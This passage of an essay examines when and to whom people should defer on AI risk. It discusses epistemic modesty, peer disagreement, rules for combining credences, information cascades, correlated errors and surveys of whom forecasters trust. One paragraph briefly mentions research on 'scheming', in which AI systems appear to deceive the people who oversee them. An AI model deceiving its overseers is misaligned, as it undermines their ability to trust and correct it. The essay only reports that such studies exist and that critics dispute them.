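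In 2021 she decided to read until she understood why others cared about AI risk. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take it less seriously. She liked Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* much better, but still thought the problem was far from practical relevance. She asked people on AGI Safety Fundamentals who already knew machine learning what had convinced them. Three replied, and all named *Superintelligence*.

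During the course she noticed that she felt relieved after each meeting, as if she had got away with something. She had been speaking as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, using the right jargon and accepting the others' assumptions. New arguments changed what she said but not her own intuitions. Someone in this position might paraphrase a researcher perfectly and still have no view of their own.

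She discovered this by writing about why she was stuck, and also found that she was afraid of the answer. If AI risk was a real priority, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it wasn't, the effective altruism movement, to which she gave much of her free time, had made a huge mistake and she might have to leave. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she stopped trying to decide, and they said yes.

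Ada had learned enough from the reading to explain what was wrong with a claim in her university's online course, that a very intelligent system would understand what people really meant by an instruction and so wouldn't do anything disastrous. But she still had no overall opinion. The designer of AGI Safety Fundamentals, who didn't find either book very persuasive, guessed that she remained unconvinced largely because her standards of evidence were unusually high, and encouraged her to keep them.

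## When should you defer, and to whom?

Ada finished her reading without her own opinion about AI risk, but she could still have asked what better-informed people believe and adopted their answer. Gregory Lewis, whom Nanda trusts on biosecurity, argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should do this about almost everything. He thinks a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally competent person. Anyone who wants to defer less needs an answer to his argument.

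### Lewis's case for modesty

Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They look at the same tree and tell each other all their reasons, after which Adam thinks it is 80% likely to be an oak and Beatrice 40%. Oliver can't see the tree and hears only the two numbers. He has no reason to favour either person, so Lewis says he should settle on 60%. If they disagreed like this about ten thousand trees, Oliver would do better by averaging their estimates than by always siding with one of them. Adam also knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, so he should say 60% too.

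Adam may feel that he has reasons Oliver lacks, such as the shape of the leaves. Lewis replies that the 80% already summarises those reasons. If Adam averages and then adjusts for the leaves, he counts them twice.

The case for deferring gets stronger with more people. If their guesses are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, to about a third of one person's error for ten people and a tenth for a hundred. Lewis compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial.

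Lewis's practical rule is to find the people who have studied a question, believe what they believe if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He cites a poll in which 38 economists were fairly evenly split on whether a minimum wage causes low-skilled workers to lose their jobs. A student fresh from an introductory economics course may think the case against a minimum wage is decisive, because firms will dismiss workers who are worth less to them than the legal minimum. All the economists know this argument, so they presumably also know something the student doesn't. A newcomer who thinks people could simply switch off a dangerous AI is in a similar position, since safety researchers have heard that argument many times.

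Lewis suggests that someone with a really new argument predict what the experts will think after reading it, adopt that view, and then show them the argument. If the experts barely change their minds, the argument was probably weaker than it seemed.

### Disagreeing with an equal

Lewis took much of this from a philosophical debate about peers, people who are equally likely to be right when they disagree. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defended the equal-weight view, according to which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own.

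Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and consider each other equally good at it. Suppose that whenever they disagree about the winner, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect to have been right about seventy times and will conclude that she is the better judge, without having learned any of the results. Elga calls this absurd, even if she really is the better judge.

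The view doesn't always require people to move halfway towards each other's answers. Elga's test is what chance you would have given yourself, before working on the question, of being right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. Suppose two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend would have said beforehand that if one answer struck her as insane, it was probably wrong, so she can trust her own arithmetic. But she can't use the disputed calculation itself as evidence that her friend is less reliable.

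This test is hard to apply to AI risk, because people who disagree about the danger usually disagree about many connected questions too, such as whether AI systems will have goals and how companies will behave. Critics of equal weight complain that it would force everyone to suspend judgement on anything controversial. Elga replies that people seldom count their opponents as peers in disputes with many connected questions. That answers the complaint, but it also allows optimists and pessimists about AI to dismiss each other. Lewis would ask both camps why they expect to be the more reliable one.

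Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal-weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a claim, but one arrives at 80% and the other at 20%. The equal-weight view moves both to 50%, even though the second reasoned well and the first badly. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal-weight view, 80% becomes the reasonable answer once they compromise on it. Kelly doubts that averaging two misreadings is enough to make the result reasonable.

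Kelly still thinks the better reasoner should take the other person's opinion into account. He describes a mathematician who finds a genuine proof and shows it to several colleagues, who independently tell her that it is unsound. They are wrong, but she should still become less sure, because even good mathematicians sometimes misjudge their own proofs. On Kelly's "total evidence view", both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it count, in proportions that vary from case to case. The opinions of many independent peers can outweigh almost everything else. In the gearbox example, the observer's look inside outweighed the opinions of three Joes but not four.

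People who misread evidence generally think they have read it correctly, and Kelly grants that they have trouble noticing the mistake. His view gives newcomers the most freedom to rely on their own judgment when the evidence is strong and easy to check, as with a short proof or an experiment they ran themselves. The direct evidence on whether people will lose control of AI is thin, so even by Kelly's standards other people's opinions should count for a lot.

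### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky attacked modesty as a general policy in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In one of his main examples, he agreed with economists who blogged that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, though he had no standing in the field. Under a policy of modesty, he would have assumed that the bank's professionals knew better.

Yudkowsky replies by looking at incentives. Someone who can predict a share price better than the market can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. The central bank's officials wouldn't have gotten rich by setting better policy, and an outsider who noticed their mistake couldn't profit by correcting it. So he trusts the market on share prices but doesn't automatically trust a central bank on monetary policy.

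Yudkowsky also objects when modest people judge themselves by category. Many people who think they reason unusually well are cranks, so a modest person concludes that anyone who thinks this is probably a crank. Yudkowsky says this ignores evidence. Dreamers often believe they are awake, and if a third of the moments in which people believe this occur in dreams, the same reasoning would require you to give a one-third chance that you are asleep now. But you have far better evidence that you are awake, even though a dreamer couldn't use it. Similarly, someone who has practised correcting known biases should count that practice when judging their own reliability.

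People who defer to others still have to use their own judgement. Yudkowsky asked an advocate of epistemic modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, and the man answered, "Just no." Someone who defers to scientists rather than priests on this question has already judged who the experts are.

Yudkowsky does defer to some people, for particular reasons. He once spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't recover), although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise a session and see what happened. The script failed. Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed, and he had wrongly thought himself the better judge, so he became more hesitant to disagree with her. He notes that outsiders would have trusted him over her at the time because he had the more impressive teaching record.

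He also saw how people could abuse his position. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, warns that careless people who look for a reason to dismiss physicists as part of a broken academic system will find one.

In his essay, Lewis answers the argument that the world is mad, though he doesn't name Yudkowsky. He asks anyone who explains away the experts, "How are you better?" If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too. A drug company may care only about favourable results, but those are easier to get if the drug works. Even someone who shows that one profession is hopeless may find that thoughtful people outside it also disagree with them.

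Lewis wants to count the mavericks who were wrong as well as those whom events later proved right. He believes that the best contrarians beat chance but are still wrong more often than not, so when one of them attacks a consensus, people should become less confident in it without switching sides. He offers no such count to support this, and Yudkowsky's successes don't provide one either.

Lewis's own credence that God exists is 10%. He discounts the majority because believers didn't reach their belief independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to take up the subject. Those corrections are sensible, but he had to choose them himself, and he concedes that doing so starts to resemble an inside view. Most philosophers also reject views as conciliatory as his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. Elga (2010),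 in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, proposes giving ground on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. Lewis makes a similar exception and admits that it is inelegant.

### What to do with an expert's number

Suppose you think a claim is 10% likely to be true and then learn that an expert thinks it is 40% likely. "Updating on the expert" could mean any of several calculations.

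| Rule | New credence | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the expert's number | 40% | The expert knows everything you know and has better judgement |
| Average the probabilities | 25% | You have the same evidence, one of you has read it correctly, and you can't tell who |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 21% | You have the same evidence, and each of you may have misjudged its strength by some factor |
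| Multiply the odds | 7% | You have separate evidence, and you both started at 50% |

Your odds are 1 to 9 and the expert's are 2 to 3. Multiplying them gives 2 to 27, or a probability of about 7%. Their geometric mean is the square root of that product, 0.27 to 1, or about 21%.

An advantage of the geometric mean over plain averaging is that it gives the same answer whether you combine your views before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose you and the expert both see a result that triples the odds. The geometric mean gives 45% either way, while averaging gives 50% if you combine first and 46% if you combine afterwards.

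Both rules fail when people know different things, as Lewis acknowledges for averaging. He borrows an example from Hal Finney in which someone flips two coins. You see that the first is heads, and a friend sees that the second is heads. Each of you reports a 50% chance that both are heads, so the average is also 50%. But if either of you had seen tails, that person would have reported zero, so you can now both be certain that both coins are heads.

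The rule of multiplying odds, which a commenter used earlier to go from 90% and 70% to 95%, comes from *Updating on the Credences of Others* by Kenny Easwaran and colleagues (2016). They show that it often gives the same result as treating the other person's credence as evidence in a full Bayesian calculation. Under this rule, an expert's 40% counts against the claim because it is below 50%. That is odd if the claim seemed very unlikely at the outset and the expert has been moving towards it. If two people start from the same credence and gather separate evidence, the more general rule is

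combined odds = your odds × expert's odds ÷ starting odds

| Where you both started | Combined credence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 88% |

With a starting point of 1%, the expert's 40% and your own 10% are both strong evidence for the claim. But combining them to get 88% is correct only if your evidence and the expert's are separate. A newcomer to AI safety has usually read the same essays as the experts, so combining the estimates would count most of the evidence twice. If the expert already knows everything the newcomer knows, adopting the 40% makes more sense.

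Elga also considers how to defer to someone when you know something they don't. He normally believes his weather forecaster, but suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and her forecast gives a 5% chance of rain. He should then believe what she would say if she knew about the seeding. An engineer who has seen an unreleased AI system could treat an outside forecaster in the same way. Asking experts what they originally believed and what evidence changed their view therefore helps, since the same number from an expert could justify a new credence of 7%, 40% or 88%, depending on their answers.

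### How a novice can judge experts

All these rules require some idea of how good the expert is. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how novices can judge this when they can't follow the technical arguments. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well the experts argue and answer one another's objections, how many other experts agree with them, what people qualified to assess their expertise think of them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

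A fluent debater may only be good at debating, and agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they copied one another. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Someone who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Nanda asks whether experts would find out if they were wrong, which helps a novice see where a useful track record could exist.

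Researchers who build AI systems find out quickly when a training method fails, so they deserve trust on what works today. Their work gives them no such feedback on whether AI will cause extinction. Superforecasters have the best forecasting records and little financial stake in the answer, but they earned those records mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and most of them know less about AI than the researchers do.

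Safety researchers have spent the most time on the arguments about AI risk and the replies to them, but many entered the field because they were already worried. Suppose a thousand machine-learning researchers read the same essays, and 100 of them then put the risk of catastrophe at 30% while the other 900 put it at 2%. Fifty of the first group and nine of the second move into safety research. A survey of those 59 would find a median of 30%, although they know nothing that the other 941 don't. Safety researchers' jobs and reputations also depend partly on the risk being real. Among people who build AI, selection may lower the estimates instead, because those who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to help build it.

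Lewis suggests checking for this by seeing who changes their mind when two groups of experts talk. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was impossible, while the physicists building one would have disagreed. An outsider could have asked whether explosives experts who talked to the physicists came to agree with them. For AI, the useful evidence would be whether sceptical researchers who study the safety arguments become more worried, and whether worried newcomers become calmer as they learn how the systems work.

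The leaders of AI laboratories see systems that nobody outside has tested. They also gain when investors expect powerful AI soon, and lose when governments restrict it. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement could be seen as advertising, since it implies that their products will be immensely powerful, but it also invited regulation. These leaders have incentives both to exaggerate the risk and to play it down, so it is hard to know which way to correct for their interests.

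A person's statements tell us more about what they believe when they expect to lose something by making them. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about the risks, but it isn't evidence that his forecasts are accurate.

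### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's track record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). By then Yudkowsky considered it almost certain that AI would kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many people gave this estimate too much weight. He was addressing readers who believed the conclusion partly because Yudkowsky did, and wasn't trying to refute Yudkowsky's arguments.

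The first of Garfinkel's three most concrete examples is from 1999, when Yudkowsky expected extremely powerful nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a single project might leap far ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power. Garfinkel thought the steady, expensive progress since then fitted Hanson's side better.

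Readers objected that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the first two predictions, and had since written at length about his youthful mistakes. That is a fair reason to discount them, although, like his later view, they are confident forecasts of sudden and overwhelming change. The third example is hard to score. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without studying human games, supported his side, because a simple general method had beaten years of accumulated human knowledge. Since he was predicting what AI would do once it could improve itself, slow progress before that point doesn't settle whether he was right.

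Readers also complained that Garfinkel had chosen Yudkowsky's failures and left out his successes, especially his worrying about AI decades before most experts did. This objection matters because the significance of a few failures depends on how many predictions were made. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of their predictions. If they made three and all three failed, they are almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly once in a thousand times. But if they made thirty, three failures is the expected number. Nobody in the dispute had a complete list of Yudkowsky's predictions, so nobody could say which case his record was closer to.

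The examples still weaken the case for adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty, because someone that confident should rarely make large mistakes. They don't show that his critics are more reliable, since many of those critics have published few forecasts and so have had few chances to be publicly wrong. Someone who became worried after studying Yudkowsky's arguments, and would remain worried if a stranger had written them, has little reason to change their mind because of Garfinkel's post.

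### How much depends on the choice of experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis about power-seeking that Thorstad questions.

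The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. We can't tell from a single survey whether learning the arguments makes people concerned or whether only concerned people bother to learn them. But an expert who has never encountered an argument hasn't rejected it, so their lack of concern is weak evidence against it. Some experts who didn't recognize a concept's name may still have considered the idea.

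The estimates of risk vary enormously between groups.

| Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will advanced AI cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power? | 5% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Will the future be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended? | 30% |
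| Superforecasters, 2026 | Will AI kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050? | 0.88% |

The first figure is from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences and journals, though most of the people contacted didn't reply. The second is from a survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with only 44 respondents. The third is the figure Robins used. The highest median is 34 times the lowest, but the groups were answering different questions. Even if nobody died, the future could be drastically worse than it might have been, and the superforecasters' question covered only the years up to 2050.

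The wording of a question has a large effect on the forecast, even within one group of experts. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The date for tasks had also been 2060 in the survey a year earlier, so someone who deferred to AI researchers on this question would have had to move their own date 13 years earlier within about a year.

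In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Deferring to one group rather than the other changes the date by three years, compared with 69 years for choosing between AI Impacts' two questions.

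Lewis mentions a way to defer without choosing one group for everything. People can work out for themselves how the considerations fit together, then defer to others on how likely each one is. In his example, early rocket scientists and astronomers agreed on how fast a spacecraft would have to accelerate, but the astronomers weren't experts on whether anyone could build a spacecraft that accelerated that fast.

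For Carlsmith's premises, this would mean asking AI researchers when the systems will become possible, people who run or study companies whether anyone will have strong reasons to build them, and safety researchers how hard it is to make them safe. Forecasters and historians of past disasters may know more about how governments would respond to a trillion dollars of damage. A newcomer would still have to decide how far to discount the safety researchers' answer on premise 3. Safety researchers have studied that question more than anyone else, but they are also the group most likely to have chosen their field because they already expected the answer to be bad.

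## What goes wrong when many people defer to the same few?

A newcomer who adopts a well-informed safety researcher's answer may end up closer to the truth than by working alone. But if hundreds of newcomers defer to the same researcher, they all inherit her mistakes, and anyone who hears them agree may think they each reached that conclusion independently. Economists have shown that a group can settle on a wrong answer in a similar way even when every member reasons correctly.

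### How a line of people stops learning

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt a new practice. At the outset, adopting is as likely to be good as bad. Each person gets a private clue, or signal, about which it is, and sees what everyone before them chose but not the signals behind those choices. Anyone who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin.

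Suppose each signal is right two-thirds of the time. The first person has only her own signal, so she follows it. The second person can work out her signal from her choice. He makes the same choice if his own signal agrees with hers, and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the two signals cancel out.

Suppose that both of them adopted, but the third person's signal tells her to reject. The first choice favours adopting by 2 to 1. The second favours it by only 5 to 4, because it may have come from a coin toss. Together they make the odds 5 to 2. Her own signal halves these to 5 to 4, so she adopts despite her signal. She would have adopted whatever her signal was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. The same is true of everyone after that, and this pattern is called an information cascade.

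If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. We can therefore work out where the line ends up by looking at one pair:

- both choose correctly: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9
- both choose wrongly: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9
- they choose differently: 2/9, and the next pair starts again

Right cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones by 5 to 2, and a long line settles on the wrong answer 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. In general, if signals are right with probability p, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is

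p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²)

The group has enough information to do much better. If nine people wrote their signals on slips of paper and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 14% of the time.

| How often a signal is right | Long line settles on the wrong answer | Majority of nine signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 27% |
| 67% | 29% | 14% |
| 80% | 14% | 2% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.1% |

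If the first two people in the line agree and a thousand others follow them, the odds that they are right are still only 5 to 2, or 71%. An observer who saw two matching signals directly would have better odds. An observer who mistook ten of those choices for ten separate signals would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1. So the group is wrong more often than it needs to be, and people who treat each choice as independent evidence will be far too sure that it is right.

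A cascade is easy to break because it depends on so little evidence. Suppose someone joins the line whose signals are known to be right 80% of the time, and her signal favours rejecting. Its odds of 4 to 1 against adopting outweigh the existing 5 to 2 in favour, so she rejects. The next person then faces odds of 8 to 5 against, which are close enough for a private signal to decide the choice, and the group starts learning again. Bikhchandani and colleagues also considered a line in which people can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. People in that line may still follow the crowd for a while, but their signals keep accumulating, and a long enough run of contrary ones will change the group's behaviour.

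One of their examples is a paper that two journals have rejected. A third referee who knows this will lean towards rejecting it too, even if the second referee was partly following the first. The same could happen to a research proposal when grantmakers know who else has turned it down.

### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested whether real people behave like this. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another held one "a" and two "b"s. The experimenters chose an urn without showing which. Six people then took turns privately looking at one ball drawn from it and guessing the urn aloud, and they earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses agreed, a person whose own draw pointed to the other urn was more likely to be right if they ignored it. Cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the rounds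 in which one was possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

Most such experiments used students. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran one with professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, who were better than students at judging how informative the earlier choices were. In later experiments with much longer lines of participants, people often broke cascades by trusting their own draws, so laboratory cascades are less permanent than the mathematics suggests.

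Unlike participants in these experiments, people who discuss AI risk can explain their reasons, choose when to speak, and look for new evidence. But when someone says only that they expect AGI by 2035, listeners have to guess how much of that conclusion came from the speaker's own evidence, much as the participants do.

### How many opinions is that really?

Lewis's point that averaging a hundred people's guesses cuts the typical error to a tenth holds only if their errors are independent. If they tend to be wrong in the same direction, the average improves much less. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. The opinions of n equally accurate people are then worth

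n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. The formula comes from comparing average squared errors. If one person's is v, the average of n correlated guesses has an average squared error of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent guesses has v/m. The formula gives the m that makes these equal.

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
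| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation r of 0.5, ten people count as fewer than two independent people, and adding another 990 makes almost no difference. A group of any size never counts as more than 1/r independent people.

Nobody has measured r for beliefs about AI risk, and measuring it would be hard while the outcomes are unknown. Copying raises r, but so can relying on the same sources. Ten people who each think hard about AI but have read the same essays and seen the same demonstrations may all overlook the same thing. Telling people to form inside views would therefore reduce copying but might not make their errors independent.

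### Ten people and a survey

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke suspected that few of the people who state AI timelines have worked them out for themselves. If so, people may be treating each other's dates as independent evidence when all of them come from the same few people (ten, in Clarke's example). He feared that people would become too reluctant to change their minds, that the community would think it had more or less settled the question because it kept hearing the same answer, and that groups of friends would drift towards the same date for no good reason. He added that it can be useful for different groups to work from different dates.

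A reader gave an example from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the reader that AI was about to gain a certain ability (the reader no longer remembers which). When the reader asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The reader spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who said that other smart people were saying it and that they had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI gained the ability about a year later. The dozen people were right to believe it would, but their agreement was little more evidence than Hassabis's opinion alone.

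In October 2022, Clarke asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong replied. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, author of the well-known timelines model. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, who came up about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

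Clarke and a colleague also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in a cluster named after Open Philanthropy, and Yudkowsky in another with his institute. So three of the five people respondents named most often may make many of the same errors.

Uneven deference also reduces the number of independent opinions. Suppose 100 people rely on ten equally good experts whose errors are independent, but 50 of them rely on the same expert and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. The average of all 100 opinions is only as accurate as the average of 3.6 experts.

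The survey can't give a figure like this for the real community. Its respondents were volunteers, they didn't say how much weight they gave each person, and they differed on what counted as deferring rather than thinking for themselves. Some may have named themselves because the community admires inside views. People lower down the list may also have been deferring to those at the top, so there may have been more deference than the answers show. The survey describes whom one group of forum users trusted in 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated it since.

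### What followers copy

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former staff member of Yudkowsky's institute, listed other harms in *Dangers of deference* (2022). People who intend to defer whatever they find have little reason to look for new evidence, so less of it reaches the group. They may also copy beliefs that nobody holds, because followers often have to guess a leader's beliefs from the leader's actions. If the leader is acting for the sake of public relations, a follower may sincerely adopt a view that the leader only pretends to have. When funders defer, hype and fraud become easier because fewer people check the claims that attract money. All these harms get worse if newcomers trust whoever others already trust, since that turns a small early lead into a large one.

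He returned to the subject in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) with an example from his own work. When people asked him around 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would say it might help us understand what kinds of AI are possible. He now wishes he had first said that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did, it seemed interesting, and he knew mathematics. He thinks Yudkowsky's early followers put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI, and that they made this mistake together because they were deferring.

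He thinks they could have avoided it while still deferring, if they had said when they were doing so. People would then have heard "Yudkowsky thinks this" instead of "everyone thinks this", and could have checked whether Yudkowsky did. He believes something similar is happening with AI timelines. Most of the money and effort for reducing the risk is now spent on the assumption that AGI will arrive within a decade, and he considers this consensus overconfident and partly unreal. He doesn't count how many people have their own reasons for believing it, so this is his impression of the field, as Clarke's was.

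Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected to the Yudkowsky example. He thought Yudkowsky had made strategic mistakes that people could see at the time, such as believing that a small, careful team could win a race to build AGI and worrying too little that the attempt would inspire others to join the race. Dai had publicly argued against these ideas when they were new. He also blamed Yudkowsky for writing so confidently and not discouraging his followers. Dai said that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied these questions first instead of deferring.

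Benson-Tilsen replied that each of the questions could take up a career, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, but he expected people and funders to keep deferring anyway and wanted to limit the damage. Despite the tone of the exchange, both thought that people had deferred to Yudkowsky too much. Dai's account shows a weakness in the proposed remedy. His objections were already public, and a follower who openly said "I'm doing this because of Yudkowsky" would still have had to read them.

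Another reader defended deference, arguing that it saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, provided they choose mainstream thinkers over contrarians. Choosing mainstream thinkers would protect people from an eccentric leader, but their errors still wouldn't be independent. Also, until recently, most mainstream academics didn't take AI risk seriously.

### A field that fits into a few buildings

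David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer that most academics used to see AI safety as "very fringe". Its researchers therefore built their own training programmes, forums and funding sources. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of them now live, work and socialise together in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the work. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

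Some critics think these ties decide which ideas the field pursues. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore the usual conferences and reinvent existing methods. Other researchers criticised studies of "scheming", in which AI systems appear to deceive the people who oversee them. They pointed out that most of these papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. They compared this work to research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it.

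Companies also filter what they publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Outsiders who rely on what the company publishes will then all miss the same results.

Working within a small circle saves researchers time. They can message someone they know instead of vetting a stranger, and they can publish on a forum the same day. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long wait in a field where models change several times a year.

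Friendships and shared funding could lead researchers to make similar errors, but these ties don't prove that they have. Colleagues may also agree because they have seen the same good evidence. And a group whose members agree with each other can still make opinion in the wider world more varied. If the early AI safety researchers had deferred to computer science professors, fewer people would have been working on the problem when AI began to improve quickly. Their isolation kept an unpopular idea from being dropped too early, much as slow communication did in Zollman's simulations, but now that the idea is popular, the same isolation mostly shields it from criticism.

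### Saying whom you trust, and what you thought before

Clarke asks people who haven't formed their own view of AI timelines to say whom they defer to, and how, instead of just giving a date. They might say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it the most, or that they don't know whom to trust. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen adds that people can say whom they trust on a question and invite a critic to debate that person. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as a serious mistake in the person's best-known argument.

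This takes effort, because people forget where they heard things, and it makes them sound less clever. It also puts a burden on Carol, who may never have asked for followers. Benson-Tilsen says he uses his own tools only a bit. People are more likely to admit deferring if others don't look down on them for it. He therefore respects open deference, though less than original work, and reserves his contempt for people who defer and pretend they haven't. The advice that pushed Nanda to form an inside view before he graduated would encourage that pretence.

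Naming Carol also stops listeners from counting her opinion many times. If a listener starts at even odds on a claim and doubles them for each of five people who endorse it, the odds become 32 to 1. A listener who learns that all five got the claim from Carol should go back to 2 to 1.

But disclosing that you are deferring doesn't restore the evidence that a cascade hides. In the model, everyone already knows that the later people are following the earlier ones, and the group still stays wrong because it doesn't know what the followers' own signals were. A person who says "I'm going along with the others, but my own signal favored rejecting" gives the group new evidence. In AI safety, this means reporting one's independent impression as well as one's all-things-considered view.

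A group looks more united than it is when its members report only the views they hold after deferring to each other. Suppose three people's own models give 20%, 50% and 80% for some claim. If each moves halfway towards the average before speaking, the others hear 35%, 50% and 65%. If they all do it again after hearing those numbers, they arrive at 42.5%, 50% and 57.5%. They now seem to agree closely, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

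Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, usually states numbers closer to what he would think without deferring, in order to avoid deference cascades. He explained this in a footnote to his reply to an essay in which the philosopher Toby Ord argued for spreading one's probabilities over a wide range of dates. In the reply, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development in less than two and a half years, and a 50% chance in less than five. Taking others' opinions into account would make his distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, though it would also raise his probability for very early dates.

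His footnote also shows the drawbacks of the practice. A reader who misses it will mistake the numbers for his final opinion, though he would plan around slightly different ones. He also finds it hard to remove other people's influence completely, because he formed his views by talking to many of them. An independent impression is also only as good as the work behind it, so a newcomer who reports one after half an hour's thought should say how long they spent.

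People can more easily keep their impressions separate if they write them down before hearing anyone else's. Kahneman's curriculum team and the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises both did this. This takes little effort in a meeting, but it can't help with opinions that people have already heard. It also doesn't remove shared errors, as when the curriculum team's private estimates were all far too short.

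A reader of *Dangers of deference* suggested deferring about what is worth investigating instead of about what is true. When someone the reader trusts is confident in a surprising claim, the reader plans to examine the same evidence and doesn't change their own model until they have. This brings new judgements into the group, but it takes far more time than accepting the claim, so it suits researchers working in their own specialty better than people who need an answer quickly.

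### Rejecting a view because outsiders hold it

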